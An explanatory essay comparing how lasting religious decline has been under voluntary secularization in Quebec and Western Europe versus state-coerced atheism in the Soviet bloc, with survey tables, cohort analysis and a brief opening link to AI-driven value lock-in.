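# Voluntary secularization and coerced atheism: which religious declines last?

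## What is being compared, and what would count as a recovery?

Religious practice fell across much of Europe and North America during the twentieth century. In Quebec and most of Western Europe, people stopped going to church over a few generations, though they were legally free to go. In the Soviet Union and the states that followed its model, governments closed churches, arrested clergy and taught atheism in school. After communist rule in Europe collapsed between 1989 and 1991, some of the religion it had suppressed came back. Little has come back in Quebec or Western Europe. One possible generalization is that a religious decline is harder to reverse when people choose it than when a state forces it on them.

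Someone who stays away from church for fear of losing a job may still want to go, and can return once the fear lifts, whereas someone who has lost interest has no reason to return. The historical record only partly fits this reasoning, because some forced declines never reversed, and religious identity recovered after communism far more than churchgoing did. People who study AI have become interested in this question because AI systems now choose or produce much of the news, entertainment and advice that people take in, mostly with their consent. If voluntary changes are the ones that last, such systems could cause lock-in without forcing anyone. Lock-in is a state in which beliefs or values have become very hard to change, even when contrary evidence turns up.

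### Practice, importance and belonging

Secularization can mean that people attend services less (practice), that religion matters less to them in their own lives (importance), or that fewer of them identify with a religion (belonging). Someone who never goes to Mass but answers "Catholic" on a form counts as belonging. *The three stages of religious decline around the world* (Stolz, de Graaf and colleagues, 2025) compared all three in surveys from 111 countries. In the average country, 40 percent of people attended weekly, 54 percent called religion very important and 88 percent identified with a religion.

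They explain the spread by differences in effort. Weekly attendance takes time and effort, while a religious label takes almost none, so populations tend to give up practice first and belonging last. In Europe, on their account, attendance began to fall in the nineteenth century and belonging only in the 1960s. If effort determines the order of decline, it may well determine the order of recovery too, and belonging would then be the easiest of the three to resume. Belief in God is a fourth measure, and much of the evidence from communist countries covers only belief.

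An invented country of 1,000 adults shows how far the measures can part.

| Adults who... | Before repression | When repression ends | Twenty years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| identify with a religion | 900 | 400 | 750 |
| call religion very important | 600 | 200 | 350 |
| attend services monthly | 500 | 100 | 80 |

After the regime falls, 350 people begin to call themselves members of the national church, many of them mainly to express their national identity. Meanwhile, 40 of the 100 remaining churchgoers die and only 20 newcomers replace them. Belonging has regained 70 percent of what it lost and importance a little over a third, while practice has kept falling. Accurate figures could therefore support a report of either religious revival or collapse, depending on the measure used.

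A rebound is a sustained rise in one of these measures after a fall, large enough to show in the whole population, so crowded churches at one Easter do not qualify. Suppose attendance in a former communist country stays at 20 percent while attendance in its western neighbors drops from 40 to 30. The gap has narrowed, but attendance in the country has not risen. Whether that counts as recovery depends on whether the country is compared with its own past or with what would probably have happened anyway.

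### Generations and individuals

A national attendance rate can fall without any adult changing their habits. Suppose the rate stays at 60 percent among people born in 1930, 30 percent among those born in 1960 and 10 percent among those born in 1990. As the oldest die and the youngest grow up, the national average keeps falling. This is cohort replacement, which Stolz and colleagues consider the main way religion declines. In their account, parents keep teaching their children a faith but stop practicing it themselves, and the children drop it. An analysis in *Religiosity Decline in Europe* of American surveys from 1972 to 2018 likewise found that generation mattered more than age.

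Adults' religious beliefs and attendance do change, though. In *Individual-level changes in religious/spiritual beliefs and behaviors over three decades*, Major-Smith, Halstead and colleagues (2023) followed parents in and around Bristol, England, from a pregnancy in the early 1990s until 28 years after the birth. Over the first nine years, 70 to 80 percent of the mothers kept the same position on belief in God. By year 28, many former Christians had switched to "none" or "other". Attendance rose while the children were small but had dropped considerably by then. Most changes of belief were slight, between "yes" and "not sure". Only about 3,600 of some 14,000 mothers answered at all four time points, and those who stayed may differ from those who left, so the study is better evidence that adults change than of how much they change.

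Religious decline is easier to reverse among people who once practised. A lapsed churchgoer of fifty still knows the hymns and when to kneel, so she can resume, while her grandson, who never went, would have to convert. Under long repression, people who remember practising die and are replaced by people who never did. A Russian aged 18 at the revolution of 1917 would have been 92 when the Soviet Union dissolved, whereas a Czech aged 18 at the communist takeover of 1948 was only 59 when the regime fell.

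Cohort replacement is also slow, so a jump within two or three years must have another cause. Adults may have changed their minds, or they may have begun to say what they already believed. The economist Timur Kuran uses the term preference falsification for cases where social or political pressure leads people to publicly express beliefs or preferences they do not hold. The sociologist Paul Froese (2004), in *Forced Secularization in Soviet Russia*, suggests that the religious revivals after the Soviet collapse partly reveal how many citizens had hidden their faith. To the extent that he is right, those revivals reversed a smaller decline than they seemed to, because private belief had never fallen as far as public statements implied.

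### Three senses of "irreversible"

A religious decline can be irreversible because people don't want to return, even where churches are open and have priests. It can also be irreversible because bishops, parents or a government try to revive religion and attendance doesn't change. Or people may no longer have the means to return, as when a district has no clergy, no church building and nobody who remembers the prayers.

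An attendance rate that stays flat for thirty years is compatible with any of these. Telling them apart takes other evidence, such as surveys of what people want, histories of attempted revivals, and counts of priests and parishes. The claim about chosen decline depends mainly on whether people want to return. A state that shoots priests destroys the means of worship but may leave the wish for it intact, whereas a slow voluntary decline can leave well-kept cathedrals and little wish to worship in them. But losing the means can also weaken the wish. Children whose parents had no church to take them to may never form it, so coercion that lasts long enough could end in the same indifference as free choice. If nobody wants to go back, it is also far from obvious that anything has gone wrong.

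### Penalties and their absence

Coerced atheism is a state's use of law, punishment, schooling and career penalties to reduce religion. The Soviet state took over all church property in 1918, made organized religious teaching of minors a crime and shut believers out of important positions, according to a 1987 paper in the Reagan Library. Dickinson (2000), in *Quantifying Religious Oppression*, drew on archival counts showing that the number of working Orthodox churches in Russia fell from 39,530 in 1917 to 14,090 in 1936 and 950 in 1940. (Some other estimates are lower still.) The clergy shrank from 66,140 to 6,376 by the eve of the Second World War, and executions peaked in 1937–39. After the war the authorities relied less on killing and more on social sanctions and substitutes for religion. Froese describes schools that sometimes told pupils to convert a relative to atheism, and a secular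 coming-of-age festival launched in Soviet Estonia in 1957. Churches there held 10,000 confirmations that year and 488 in 1970. Barro, Dewitte and Iannaccone (2025), in *Looking Backward*, contrast the vigorous campaigns in the Soviet Union and East Germany with more moderate policies in communist Poland and Yugoslavia.

Western governments did nothing comparable. In *Why did religiosity decrease in the Western World during the twentieth century?*, Franck and Iannaccone chose ten countries, including Canada, France, Ireland, the Netherlands and Sweden, because they had been democracies throughout the century and had no policy of encouraging or discouraging churchgoing. Voluntary decline, meaning a fall in religion without penalties for being religious, is still a matter of degree. Franck and Iannaccone trace much of the fall to the welfare state, which offered schooling and health care that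 people had once sought from churches. A family that stops attending because the state now runs the hospital has chosen freely, but the government changed its options.

### Attendance before the surveys

To compare the two kinds of decline, researchers need attendance figures from well before the first large international surveys of the 1980s, but communist states left little such data. Froese notes that the Soviet government kept no usable record of church attendance. Its 1937 census asked about religion, but officials suppressed the results after about 56 percent of the population said they were believers. Dickinson cites evidence that officials also recorded who the believers were. In the 1960s, a Soviet survey of 60,000 people in the Voronezh region found that 22 percent were religious, while figures from religious groups implied that about half of the Soviet population was. Neither number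 is very reliable, because it was risky for people to answer such questions.

The economist Barro and his colleagues instead used survey respondents' memories of religious attendance. In 1991, 1998, 2008 and 2018, the International Social Survey Program (ISSP), which asks the same questions of national samples in many countries, asked people how often their mother and father had attended services during the respondent's childhood, and how often they themselves had gone at age 11 or 12. In the Harvard Gazette's *Data bolsters theory about plunging Catholic Mass attendance* (2025), Iannaccone likened this to "a telephone call across time". He suspected that people living under oppressive regimes would answer more honestly about the past than about the present.

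Each person's answers are dated to the survey year minus their age plus 12, so an 80-year-old interviewed in 1991 describes 1923. The economists pooled the answers into five-year intervals. Their figure for 1960 combines people in their early forties in 1991 with people of about 50 in 1998, 60 in 2008 and 70 in 2018. They counted a parent as a monthly attender if the answer was "about once a month" or more often, averaged mothers with fathers, and dropped any interval with fewer than 20 answers. The surveys asked 203,423 people, of whom 197,630 gave usable information. The resulting series cover 66 countries, some back to the 1920s. A typical point on a country's line rests on about 200 answers, so its sampling error is up to 7 percentage points either way. With only 20 answers, the error is closer to 22 points, so short-term fluctuations in the early decades mean little.

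With these series the economists found a relative fall in Catholic attendance after the Second Vatican Council of 1962–65, and no systematic recovery of attendance after communism. How far such findings deserve trust depends on the quality of the memories. Where recollections overlap with surveys taken at the time, the two agree closely on which countries and years were high or low:

| Compared with | Coverage | Mean rate, recalled | Mean rate, reported at the time | Correlation |
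|---|---|---|---|---|
| ISSP, 1990–2010 (monthly) | 36 countries | 36.3% | 31.9% | 0.93 |
| World Values Survey, 1980–2015 (monthly) | 48 countries | 41.6% | 40.1% | 0.90 |
| Gallup, 1968 (weekly) | 11 countries | 29.4% | 26.8% | 0.97 |

The recalled rate is a little higher every time. Wording may account for part of the gap in the ISSP comparison, because the question about current attendance usually leaves out weddings, funerals and baptisms. Surveys taken at the time are also imperfect. *A Review of Church Attendance Measures* (Smith 1996) discusses research which found that Americans grossly overreport weekly churchgoing. Barro and colleagues also checked whether memories drift by comparing answers about the same countries and the same years of childhood. People interviewed in 1991 put parental attendance at 52.5 percent on average, and people interviewed in 2008 put it at 53.9 percent.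 The small difference suggests that forgetting did little to change the answers, but this check would not detect a tendency to overstate parents' attendance if everyone shared it and it stayed the same over time.

Psychologists have tested such memories by asking the same people the same questions years apart. Hayward, Maselko and Meador (2012), in *Recollections of Childhood Religious Identity and Behavior*, found that adults' memories of whether they had been religious as children shifted to match their present identity, while memories of childhood churchgoing were steadier and did not follow adult behavior. About 25 percent changed their account of their childhood identity and 10 percent their account of attendance, according to a summary on Patheos, *Recollections of childhood religion* (2012). Attendance is therefore the right thing to ask about, but this means that the long series cover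 only practice, and no comparable data exist for importance or belonging before modern surveys.

Other weaknesses affect the comparison more directly. Franck and Iannaccone expected older people to misremember attendance as higher than it was, which would make declines look steeper. Barro and colleagues later estimated that the oldest respondents overstate attendance by 2 to 3 percentage points, too little to create falls of 30 or 40 points. The data on parents also exclude childless adults and overrepresent people with large families. In the ISSP recollections that Froese reproduces, only 4 percent of Russian parents attended church by 1970, and in half of those families the children did not go with them. Some parents under communism may have practiced without their children knowing. If so, the figures for those years are too low. That error would make a later recovery look larger, so it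 cannot explain why the economists saw so little of one.

The checks are also weakest for early Soviet Russia, where the comparison most needs them. For the 1940s, the economists could test recollections only against polls from the United States and Canada, and no such poll exists for Stalin's Russia. Their Russian series begin in 1925 for children and around 1930 for adults, several years after the revolution, so they don't measure churchgoing before the Bolsheviks took power. Most of the series stop around 2010, which leaves about twenty years after the Soviet collapse in which a rebound could show.

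## How did Quebec lose its religious practice, and how free was the change?

For Quebec, unlike early Soviet Russia, researchers have polls from before the decline began. In the 1950s Quebec, a mainly French-speaking Canadian province, may have had the highest church attendance in North America. By the late 2010s its monthly attendance rate was the lowest of any province. No government punished anyone for going to Mass during that time, so Quebec looks like a clear case of voluntary decline, though how clear depends partly on how free Quebecers had been to stay away before the decline.

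### A church that ran schools and hospitals

Before 1960, the Catholic Church had a near monopoly over education, health care and social services for French-speaking Quebecers, as Seljak (1996) recounts in *Why the Quiet Revolution was "Quiet"*. Two religious committees directed the public schools, and bishops held half the seats on the more powerful one, the Catholic committee. Dioceses and religious orders ran almost all of the province's classical colleges, about forty schools that prepared pupils for university. All three French-language universities were Catholic. Maurice Duplessis, premier from 1944 to 1959, declared Quebec a Catholic province.

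Much of this was fairly new. Between 1900 and 1930, as the province industrialized, the Church built up organizations for every part of modern town life, and it later sponsored labor unions, farmers' cooperatives, credit unions and newspapers. French-Canadian nationalists mostly distrusted the state and wanted the Church to hold the nation together. For a French-speaking Quebecer, leaving the Church would have meant breaking with a social and national institution as well as a religion. The same nationalism produced crusades against Jews, socialists and Jehovah's Witnesses.

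All this took a large staff. According to LEARN Quebec, an educational website, there were 9,000 clergy in 1901, 25,000 in 1931, 54,000 in 1960 and 33,000 in 1981. These totals evidently include nuns and brothers, since they fit Seljak's figure of more than 50,000 nuns, priests and brothers in 1962. A table in La Révolution tranquille's *The Decline of the Catholic Religion* gives 45,000 nuns and 46,000 priests for 1961. The number of nuns is believable, but the number of priests cannot be right. Quebec gained only 120 new priests that year, and at that pace ordaining 46,000 would have taken almost four centuries. If there were 45,000 nuns, LEARN Quebec's 1960 total leaves room for about 9,000 priests and brothers. By 1981 ordinations had fallen to 20 a year.

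The Church was already losing influence when its staff was at its largest. According to a Université Laval summary of his work, Raymond Lemieux, a scholar of Quebec Catholicism, dates the Church's weakening hold on the cities to the years between the world wars. Recruiting priests and nuns became harder in the 1950s. Church leaders were worried enough to train their own social researchers to study local conditions as part of a campaign to win people back.

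### The Quiet Revolution

The Liberal Party under Jean Lesage won power in June 1960 with the support of a new middle class of university-trained laypeople, many of whom worked in the Church's schools, hospitals and charities. They wanted a more efficient and more democratic administration, and they resented the clerics who held the best posts. Over the next few years, the government took over education, health care and social services, and nationalized the electricity companies. The state bureaucracy grew by 42.6 percent between 1960 and 1965. This period of fast and peaceful state-building is known as the Quiet Revolution.

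The change coincided with the Second Vatican Council, the assembly of the world's Catholic bishops that met from 1962 to 1965. The council affirmed freedom of conscience and gave up the idea that a state should impose Catholicism, so Quebecers could criticize the old order and remain good Catholics. The bishops would not lead the conservatives who wanted that order back. In 1964, the Jesuit journal *Relations* attacked the government's school reform, Bill 60, as a step toward totalitarian democracy. By 1973, under new editors, the journal supported an independent and socialist Quebec.

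The Catholic labor confederation and the Catholic teachers' corporation soon took secular names, and the Catholic farmers' union did the same in the 1970s. Many priests and nuns left religious life. In 1968 the Church set up the Dumont Commission to study its relations with laypeople, and the commission accepted that the Church had lost its official position for good. This conclusion meant that the Church would not run the province again, but it did not address whether people would return to Mass. By 1970 nearly all the groups that wanted to rebuild Quebec on Catholic social teaching had disappeared. During the 1980 referendum on independence, the bishops declined to tell anyone how to vote.

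### Which attendance figures to trust

The most commonly cited figure is that 88 percent of Quebec's Catholics went to Mass every week in the late 1950s. The Catholic Register (2022), a Canadian newspaper, dates it to 1957 and Seljak to 1958. Seljak took it from a table in *Unknown Gods*, a 1993 book by the sociologist Reginald Bibby. Later polls put weekly attendance at 85 percent in 1965, 65 percent in 1970 and 38 percent in 1980.

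Quebec's bishops gave the pope much lower figures, reporting that 60 percent of Catholics attended regularly in 1960 and 25 percent by 1984, according to Christianity Today's *Quebec's Bishops Hope Their Dwindling Church Will Rebound*. The two figures for around 1960 differ by 28 percentage points, far too much for sampling error to explain.

The polls and the bishops probably measured different things. The polls recorded what people said about themselves. The bishops' 60 percent looks like a parish count, because La Révolution tranquille reports that 40 percent of Quebecers in the 1950s did not regularly attend Mass at their parish church. A parish count misses people who worship elsewhere. The bishops also compared attendance with a total of 5.6 million Catholics, which must include babies and people too ill to go. If a fifth of all Catholics were too young or too sick, and 88 percent of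 the others went every week, only 70 percent of all Catholics would be in church. Exaggeration in the polls could account for much of the remaining 10 points, since Americans are known to overstate their churchgoing heavily.

The two accounts agree much better on the size of the fall. The rate of practice fell by 57 percent of its starting value in the polls between 1957 and 1980, and by 58 percent in the bishops' figures between 1960 and 1984. The true level of practice in the 1950s is uncertain, but Quebec lost more than half of it within about a generation.

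Later surveys mostly report monthly attendance in the whole population. Bibby and Archambault (2008), in *La religion à la carte au Québec*, used national surveys that Bibby had mailed out every five years since 1975. In Quebec, 42 percent of adults attended at least monthly in 1975, 39 percent in 1985, 32 percent in 1995 and 22 percent in 2005. Cornelissen, in *Religiosity in Canada and its evolution from 1985 to 2019*, used Statistics Canada's General Social Survey, which found 48 percent in 1985 and 14 percent in 2017–19. Statistics Canada's figure for 1985 is probably more accurate, because its national samples usually had between 10,000 and 30,000 people, whereas Bibby had only 378 respondents in Quebec in 2005, with a margin of error of about 6 points.

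In the 1960s, a "regular" churchgoer went every Sunday of the year, but by 2001 the term included people who went two to four times a month. Comparing "regular" attendance across those decades therefore understates the decline.

The table sets practice beside the share of Quebecers who called themselves Catholic in the census.

| Period | Weekly Mass, Catholics | Monthly attendance, everyone | Catholic in the census |
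|---|---|---|---|
| 1957–61 | 88% | – | 88% |
| 1965 | 85% | – | – |
| 1970–71 | 65% | – | 87% |
| 1975 | – | 42% | – |
| 1980–81 | 38% | – | 87% |
| 1985 | – | 39% or 48% | – |
| About 1990 | 29% | – | 86% |
| 2001–05 | – | 22% | 83% |
| 2011 | – | – | 74.7% |
| 2017–19 | – | 14% | – |
| 2021 | – | – | 53.8% |

### Adults stopped going, and many of their children never started

A drop from 85 to 38 percent in fifteen years is too fast for cohort replacement alone. Adults must have changed their habits, and Bibby and Archambault's figures confirm it. The 1957 figure of 88 percent covers only people born before 1946, because anyone born later was too young for an adult poll. By 1975, only 59 percent of Quebec Catholics in that older group attended at least once a month. Unless the early poll was badly inflated, about a third of the group's churchgoers had stopped attending regularly.

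Monthly attendance in the same older generation hardly changed afterward, going from 58 percent in 1990 to 53 percent in 2005. Attendance among baby boomers, born between 1946 and 1965, started far lower and kept falling, from 31 percent in 1975 to 23 percent in 1990 and 12 percent in 2005. Among Catholics born later, 16 percent attended monthly in 2005. From the mid-1970s on, the decline came mostly from older churchgoers dying and boomers continuing to leave. It also spread outward from Montreal, the largest city, where monthly attendance was 37 percent in 1975, compared with 50 percent in the rest of Quebec. By 2005 it was just over 20 percent in both.

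The people who stopped practising in the 1960s and 1970s could have returned. Their parish churches were open, they had known the prayers since childhood, and the province still had tens of thousands of clergy. Few returned, which suggests that most did not want to.

Bibby disagreed. He thought that Quebecers still wanted religion and that the Church was failing to offer a kind they could use. In his 2005 survey, he asked people who attended less than monthly whether they would get more involved if they were certain that it would benefit them or their families. Among Quebec Catholics, 63 percent said yes or perhaps. But they were asked to assume a benefit that many of them may have doubted, and answering "perhaps" committed them to nothing. Bibby and Archambault also projected that, if nothing changed, monthly attendance among Quebec's Catholics would fall to around 15 percent by about 2025.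 Cornelissen found that it was already 14 percent in 2017–19, so whatever the Church offered after 2005 had not brought back the people who said yes or perhaps.

### Catholics who did not go to church

Although religious practice collapsed, the share of Quebecers who called themselves Catholic fell by only 5 percentage points between 1961 and 2001. Sociologists call this cultural Catholicism, meaning that people identify with the Church and use it for the main events of life, but give it little place from week to week. In Bibby's 2005 survey, 87 percent of the Quebec Catholics who attended services less than monthly had asked the Church for a ceremony after a birth, and 66 percent expected to ask for a funeral. Nearly nine in ten believed in God, though only 39 percent prayed every week.

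One account of this pattern, based on counts of baptisms, first communions, weddings and funerals as well as Sunday attendance, treats cultural Catholicism as a stable arrangement with its own period in Quebec's history, not simply a late stage of secularization. The label survived because "Catholic" had for generations also meant "one of us" to French Canadians, and it could keep that meaning after the state took over the schools and hospitals. Around 1990, 29 percent of Quebec's Catholics attended Sunday Mass, but most still insisted on Catholic religious instruction for their children.

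The account also explains why other churches made so little headway in Quebec. If a religious label mainly expresses national belonging, better preaching at another church is no reason to change it. When Bibby asked in 2000 whether people would consider switching to another religious tradition, 97 percent of the Catholics who attended less than weekly said no. This differs from what some sociologists would expect, because they treat religions as competing firms and think rivals will win over the people whom a complacent monopoly neglects.

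But parents who passed on the label often passed on little else. Cornelissen's breakdown by year of birth covers Quebecers of all religions in 2017–19:

| Year of birth | Has a religion | Finds beliefs important | Attends monthly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1940–59 | 93% | 60% | 18% |
| 1960–79 | 88% | 47% | 11% |
| 1980–99 | 70% | 32% | 8% |

In every generation, practice is the lowest measure of religiosity and belonging the highest, the same order that Stolz and colleagues describe worldwide. The youngest group is the first in which a large minority has also dropped the religious label. Of those who kept it, 62 percent said their beliefs mattered little or not at all in how they lived.

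Catholic identification then fell as well. The Catholic Register reports that the Catholic share of Quebec's population dropped from 74.7 percent in 2011 to 53.8 percent in 2021. This 21-point loss is four times what Quebec had lost in the forty years before 2001. Seljak told the newspaper that the "ungluing" of Catholicism from French Quebec identity had surprised even the sociologists who predicted it. He noted that the growing group of Canadians without a religion increasingly includes the children of people who left, and that these children have never known formal religion.

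Many Quebecers still care about church buildings. Lux (2026) studied three disputed church closures of 2013–15, in Rimouski, Quebec City and a village near Drummondville, chosen from more than 600 cases. He describes a shift from lived religion to religious memory, in which churches matter as heritage. Closures on that scale could also change why Quebec's decline is irreversible. The people who first stopped practising could return but did not want to, while their grandchildren may not have a parish to attend.

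### Why practice fell so fast

The growth of the welfare state is the obvious explanation, and Franck and Iannaccone's argument about it seems to fit Quebec, except for the timing. By 1965 the state had been taking over the Church's work for five years, yet weekly Mass attendance had only slipped from 88 to 85 percent. The steep fall came afterward. A delay is plausible, because a family can get used to a public hospital long before it stops going to Mass on Sundays. But a delayed effect is hard to distinguish from the effect of anything else that happened in the late 1960s.

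Other historians look for the causes of the change inside the Church. According to its publisher's summary, Gauvreau's *The Catholic Origins of Quebec's Quiet Revolution, 1931-1970* gives a central role to Catholic youth movements, in which laypeople developed the ideas behind the reforms. On this view, ordinary Quebecers experienced the Quiet Revolution mainly as a change in what it meant to be Catholic. Gould (1999), in *Les élites catholiques et la modernisation du système scolaire au Quebec, 1940-1964*, likewise found that school reform started within Catholic education. From 1940, rising enrollment forced administrators to coordinate and finance three separate school structures, and they built a bureaucracy to do it. This work explains well why the revolution was quiet, since both sides included many Catholics. It explains less well why the churches emptied, because reformers who wanted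 a freer and more personal faith weren't trying to end Sunday Mass.

The Church's teaching on contraception and women may have given Quebec Catholics a more personal reason to stop attending. In 1968 the pope reaffirmed the ban on artificial birth control, and weekly attendance fell by 20 points between 1965 and 1970. Quebec Catholics did stop obeying the ban. By 2005, 84 percent of those who attended monthly approved of contraception, as did 94 percent of those who attended less. Feminist criticism of the Church also became prominent. In *Générations, sécularisation et critique du sexisme au Québec*, Lefebvre (2018) reread a survey from the early 1990s to trace what she calls a female strand of religious criticism. But women in Canada as a whole are still more religious than men on every measure Cornelissen used, so anger at the Church's teaching about women cannot have driven women out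 faster than men everywhere.

There is a broader difficulty with both the birth-control ban and Vatican II as explanations. Catholics in the rest of Canada had the same pope and the same council, and their attendance held up much better:

| Monthly attendance | 1975 | 1990 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catholics in Quebec | 51% | 39% | 24% |
| Catholics in the rest of Canada | 62% | 48% | 53% |

Immigration may explain part of this gap, because immigrants attend religious services more often than people born in Canada, but something particular to Quebec must also have contributed.

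Tremblay-Auger (2024), in *Institutions and Rapid Religious Reversals*, proposes that the tie between Church and state explains Quebec's loss of religious practice. In his theory, religious public institutions make people more religious, and religious people vote for policies that keep those institutions religious. When institutions and personal religiosity depend heavily on each other, this feedback keeps religiosity high for a long time, but it also magnifies any shock that lowers it.

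A made-up example, much simpler than his model, shows how much the strength of the loop matters. Suppose a shock cuts attendance by 5 points. If each point lost weakens religious institutions enough to cause a further loss of 0.2 points, the losses run 5, 1, 0.2 and so on, and eventually total 6.25 points. If each point lost causes a further loss of 0.8 points, the losses run 5, 4, 3.2 and so on, and eventually total 25 points, four times as many.

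Tremblay-Auger argues that small federal payments and a shortage of recruits weakened the Church's welfare system in Quebec in the 1950s. After this shock, the province moved in the 1960s to a new equilibrium, with a generous secular welfare state and low religiosity. The other provinces had looser ties between church and state and saw no such reversal. He supports the argument with a combined set of 80 historical polls and extends it to the Netherlands, Sweden and Ireland.

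His theory fits the speed of the collapse and its restriction to Quebec better than the alternatives. But Catholic instruction continued in Quebec's schools long after the 1960s, which counts against the theory because, by his logic, it should have slowed the fall. In a survey of 1,263 Catholic high school students, which Christianity Today reported alongside the bishops' figures, 92 percent believed in God but only 18 percent attended church regularly. Religious schooling seems to have helped sustain belief without doing much for practice.

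If he is right, the decline may have lasted because secular institutions and secular voters now support each other, as religious ones once did, rather than because people chose it. A small revival would then fade, but a large enough shock could make religious practice rise as fast as it fell. Both explanations predict much the same attendance in Quebec so far, so we can't tell from the attendance data which is correct.

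### Pressure to be Catholic

Quebec's decline was voluntary, but the earlier devotion was less clearly voluntary. A teacher or nurse who stopped going to Mass in 1950 probably worked for the Church, as did her children's teachers. In *From Rechristianization to Contestation*, the historian Michael Gauvreau describes the Church before 1960 as successful in "imposing" on most of Quebec "what appeared to be a unanimity" of values. He quotes Jean-Paul Gignac, who told the Dumont Commission in 1970 that Catholicism had left his generation "strangely traumatized".

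Many ordinary people gave similar reasons. André Charron cites Bibby's 1975 finding that 66 percent of Quebecers attributed their withdrawal to disappointment with the Church and a reaction against the religion imposed on them as children. People often recast their motives in hindsight, and resentment of the Church was fashionable by 1975, but the share is still large.

If some people in Quebec went to church in 1957 because of social pressure, then part of the fall in attendance after 1965 came from people who stopped pretending to be devout, which is an example of what Kuran calls preference falsification. Quebec would then resemble the communist countries more than it seems to, because in both places people had behaved as an institution expected and stopped when the pressure eased. The two cases would be better evidence that behavior drifts toward what people privately want than that a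 change lasts because people chose it.

But pressure can explain only part of the decline. If the parish counts are roughly right, about 40 percent of Quebecers were already missing regular Mass at their own church in the 1950s, so staying away can't have been very dangerous. Pressure also doesn't explain why boomers' monthly attendance fell from 31 to 12 percent between 1975 and 2005. By 1975 the Church had little power over anyone's career, and the people who still went presumably wanted to.

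Conservative Catholics at the time thought the state was being coercive. Richard Arès, a Jesuit who wrote in *Relations*, argued that Catholic families had created the Church's schools and hospitals and had freely put the Church in charge of them, so the state was violating their democratic rights. He had a point about institutions, because parents who wanted the old arrangement could not keep it for themselves once the government had replaced it. But they could vote against the government, and many rural Catholics did. They backed the Union nationale, the traditional conservative party, and when it adopted a program much like the Liberals', many moved to a smaller party, the Ralliement créditiste. They lost in free elections and could still go to Mass.

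### The secularism laws came afterward

Quebec has since restricted religious expression by law, and supporters of the restrictions often say they complete the Quiet Revolution. Active History's *The religious roots of Quebec secularism* (2018) quotes Jean-François Lisée, a minister in the government that proposed a Charter of Values in 2013, who called the charter "the next logical step along the path of secularization". The charter never passed, but Bill 21, of 2019, bars teachers, police officers, judges and some other public employees from wearing religious symbols at work. Bill 94 extended the ban to other school staff in 2025. The legislature adopted Bill 9 on April 2, 2026, by 76 votes to 28. Introvigne, a fierce critic of the law, writes in *Quebec's Bill 9* (2026) that it pushes prayer and worship out of public institutions and tightly controls them in public spaces.

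These laws cannot have caused the fall in attendance. Weekly Mass attendance had already dropped to 38 percent by 1980, and only 14 percent of Quebecers attended monthly in 2017–19, mostly before Bill 21 passed. The law more plausibly influenced whether people call themselves Catholic. The sociologist Sarah Wilkins-Laflamme links the debates over Bill 21 to the later fall in the number who do. Such a link would make sense if people had kept the label mainly as a sign of national identity, because a nonpracticing Catholic has less reason to keep it once politicians treat secularism as part of being a Quebecer.

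The law may have had this influence, but the dates suggest that it was probably not very large. Cornelissen found that 62 percent of Quebecers aged 15 and over were Catholic in 2017–19. The census also includes younger children, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but they suggest that more than half of the fall in the Catholic share between 2011 and 2021 came before the law took effect. Earlier disputes, including the one over the charter, may have contributed. But the Christian share of Canada's whole population also fell by 14 percentage points in those ten years, and a Quebec law is unlikely to have caused people in Ontario to stop calling themselves Christian.

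The laws matter more for the future of religion in Quebec than for the Catholic decline. They most affect religious minorities whose faith involves visible dress, and Quebec's religious minorities are now more observant than its Catholics. Between 1985 and 2017–19, the share of Quebecers with a religion other than Catholicism doubled from 9 to 18 percent, and 26 percent of them attended services monthly, compared with 14 percent of Catholics. A Muslim woman who wears a headscarf and wants to start teaching in a Quebec public school now faces a career penalty for her religion. No Catholic faced such a penalty for going to Mass in 1970.

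## How did religion decline in Western Europe without force?

Churchgoing fell unusually fast in Quebec, but it also fell across most of the rich world. Based on recollections gathered by Barro and colleagues, about 55 percent of adults in the Global North attended services monthly at the end of the Second World War, and 28 percent did in 2010. The Global North here means Europe, North America, Israel, Japan, South Korea, Australia and New Zealand. In the Global South, attendance stayed between 50 and 55 percent from 1950 on, even though many of those countries grew much richer.

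Individual Western countries are a better measure of voluntary decline than the northern average, because about a third of the countries in that average spent decades under communism. Monthly attendance in France fell from 55 percent in 1930 to 10 percent in 2010. In Scandinavia it was already low in the 1930s and seems to have reached a floor of 10 to 15 percent by the 1970s. In Ireland it was still 84 percent in 2000.

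### Four national declines

Researchers measured attendance differently in the four countries below, so the rows can't be compared directly with each other.

| Country | Measure of practice | Practice | Belonging |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Monthly, any religion | 37% (1971), 17% (2012), 13% (2025) | Any religion: 55% (2010), 42% (2025) |
| Britain | Weekly, Christian services | 8% (2018), 5% (2025) | Any religion: 49% (2025) |
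| Ireland | Weekly | 91% (1973–74), 81% (1990), 36% (2008), 23% (2024) | Catholic: 84% (2011) |
| Spain | Sunday Mass | 68% (1973), 40% (1978), 17% (2010) | Catholic: about 90% (late 1970s), 55% (2025) |

The Dutch attendance figures for 1971 and 2012 come from Statistics Netherlands' *Over half of the Dutch population are not religious*. Attendance has since nearly stopped falling, while religious affiliation has continued to decline, according to Statistics Netherlands' *Limburg is the only province where most people still identify as religious* (2026). The two measures can rank provinces in opposite orders. In mostly Catholic Limburg, 58 percent of people claim a religion and 8 percent attend services monthly, whereas in Zeeland, which has many more Protestants, 49 percent claim a religion and 18 percent attend monthly. Nationally, 14 percent of Catholics attend monthly, compared with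 53 percent of Protestants. Catholics are the country's largest religious group but make up only about a sixth of its regular worshippers.

NatCen's *No revival in sight*, which reports the British Social Attitudes survey, covers only the end of a much longer decline in Britain. Among people aged 70 and over, weekly attendance at Christian services fell from 18 to 9 percent between 2017 and 2025. Among adults under 35, it stayed between 3 and 5 percent. The survey switched from face-to-face interviews to online answers in 2020, and people may find it easier to say online that they don't go to church. Some of the drop since 2018 may therefore come from the new method, although the pandemic also closed churches in 2020.

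Ireland's decline started late. No law required anyone to attend Mass, but the Church had great influence over schools and health care, and until the 1970s the constitution recognized its "special position". Conway's *Is Ireland a nation of á la carte Catholics?* reports that weekly attendance fell from 91 percent in a survey the bishops commissioned in 1973–74 to 36 percent in an international survey of 2008. The European Social Survey still had 35.8 percent attending weekly in results that The Irish Times' *Ireland remains one of the most religious countries in Europe* reported in 2017. In the same survey, the rate was 21 percent in 2022 and 23 percent in 2024, according to RTÉ's *Irish Catholics among Europe's 'more practising'*. Ireland seems to have lost a large share of its remaining churchgoers in about five years that included the pandemic.

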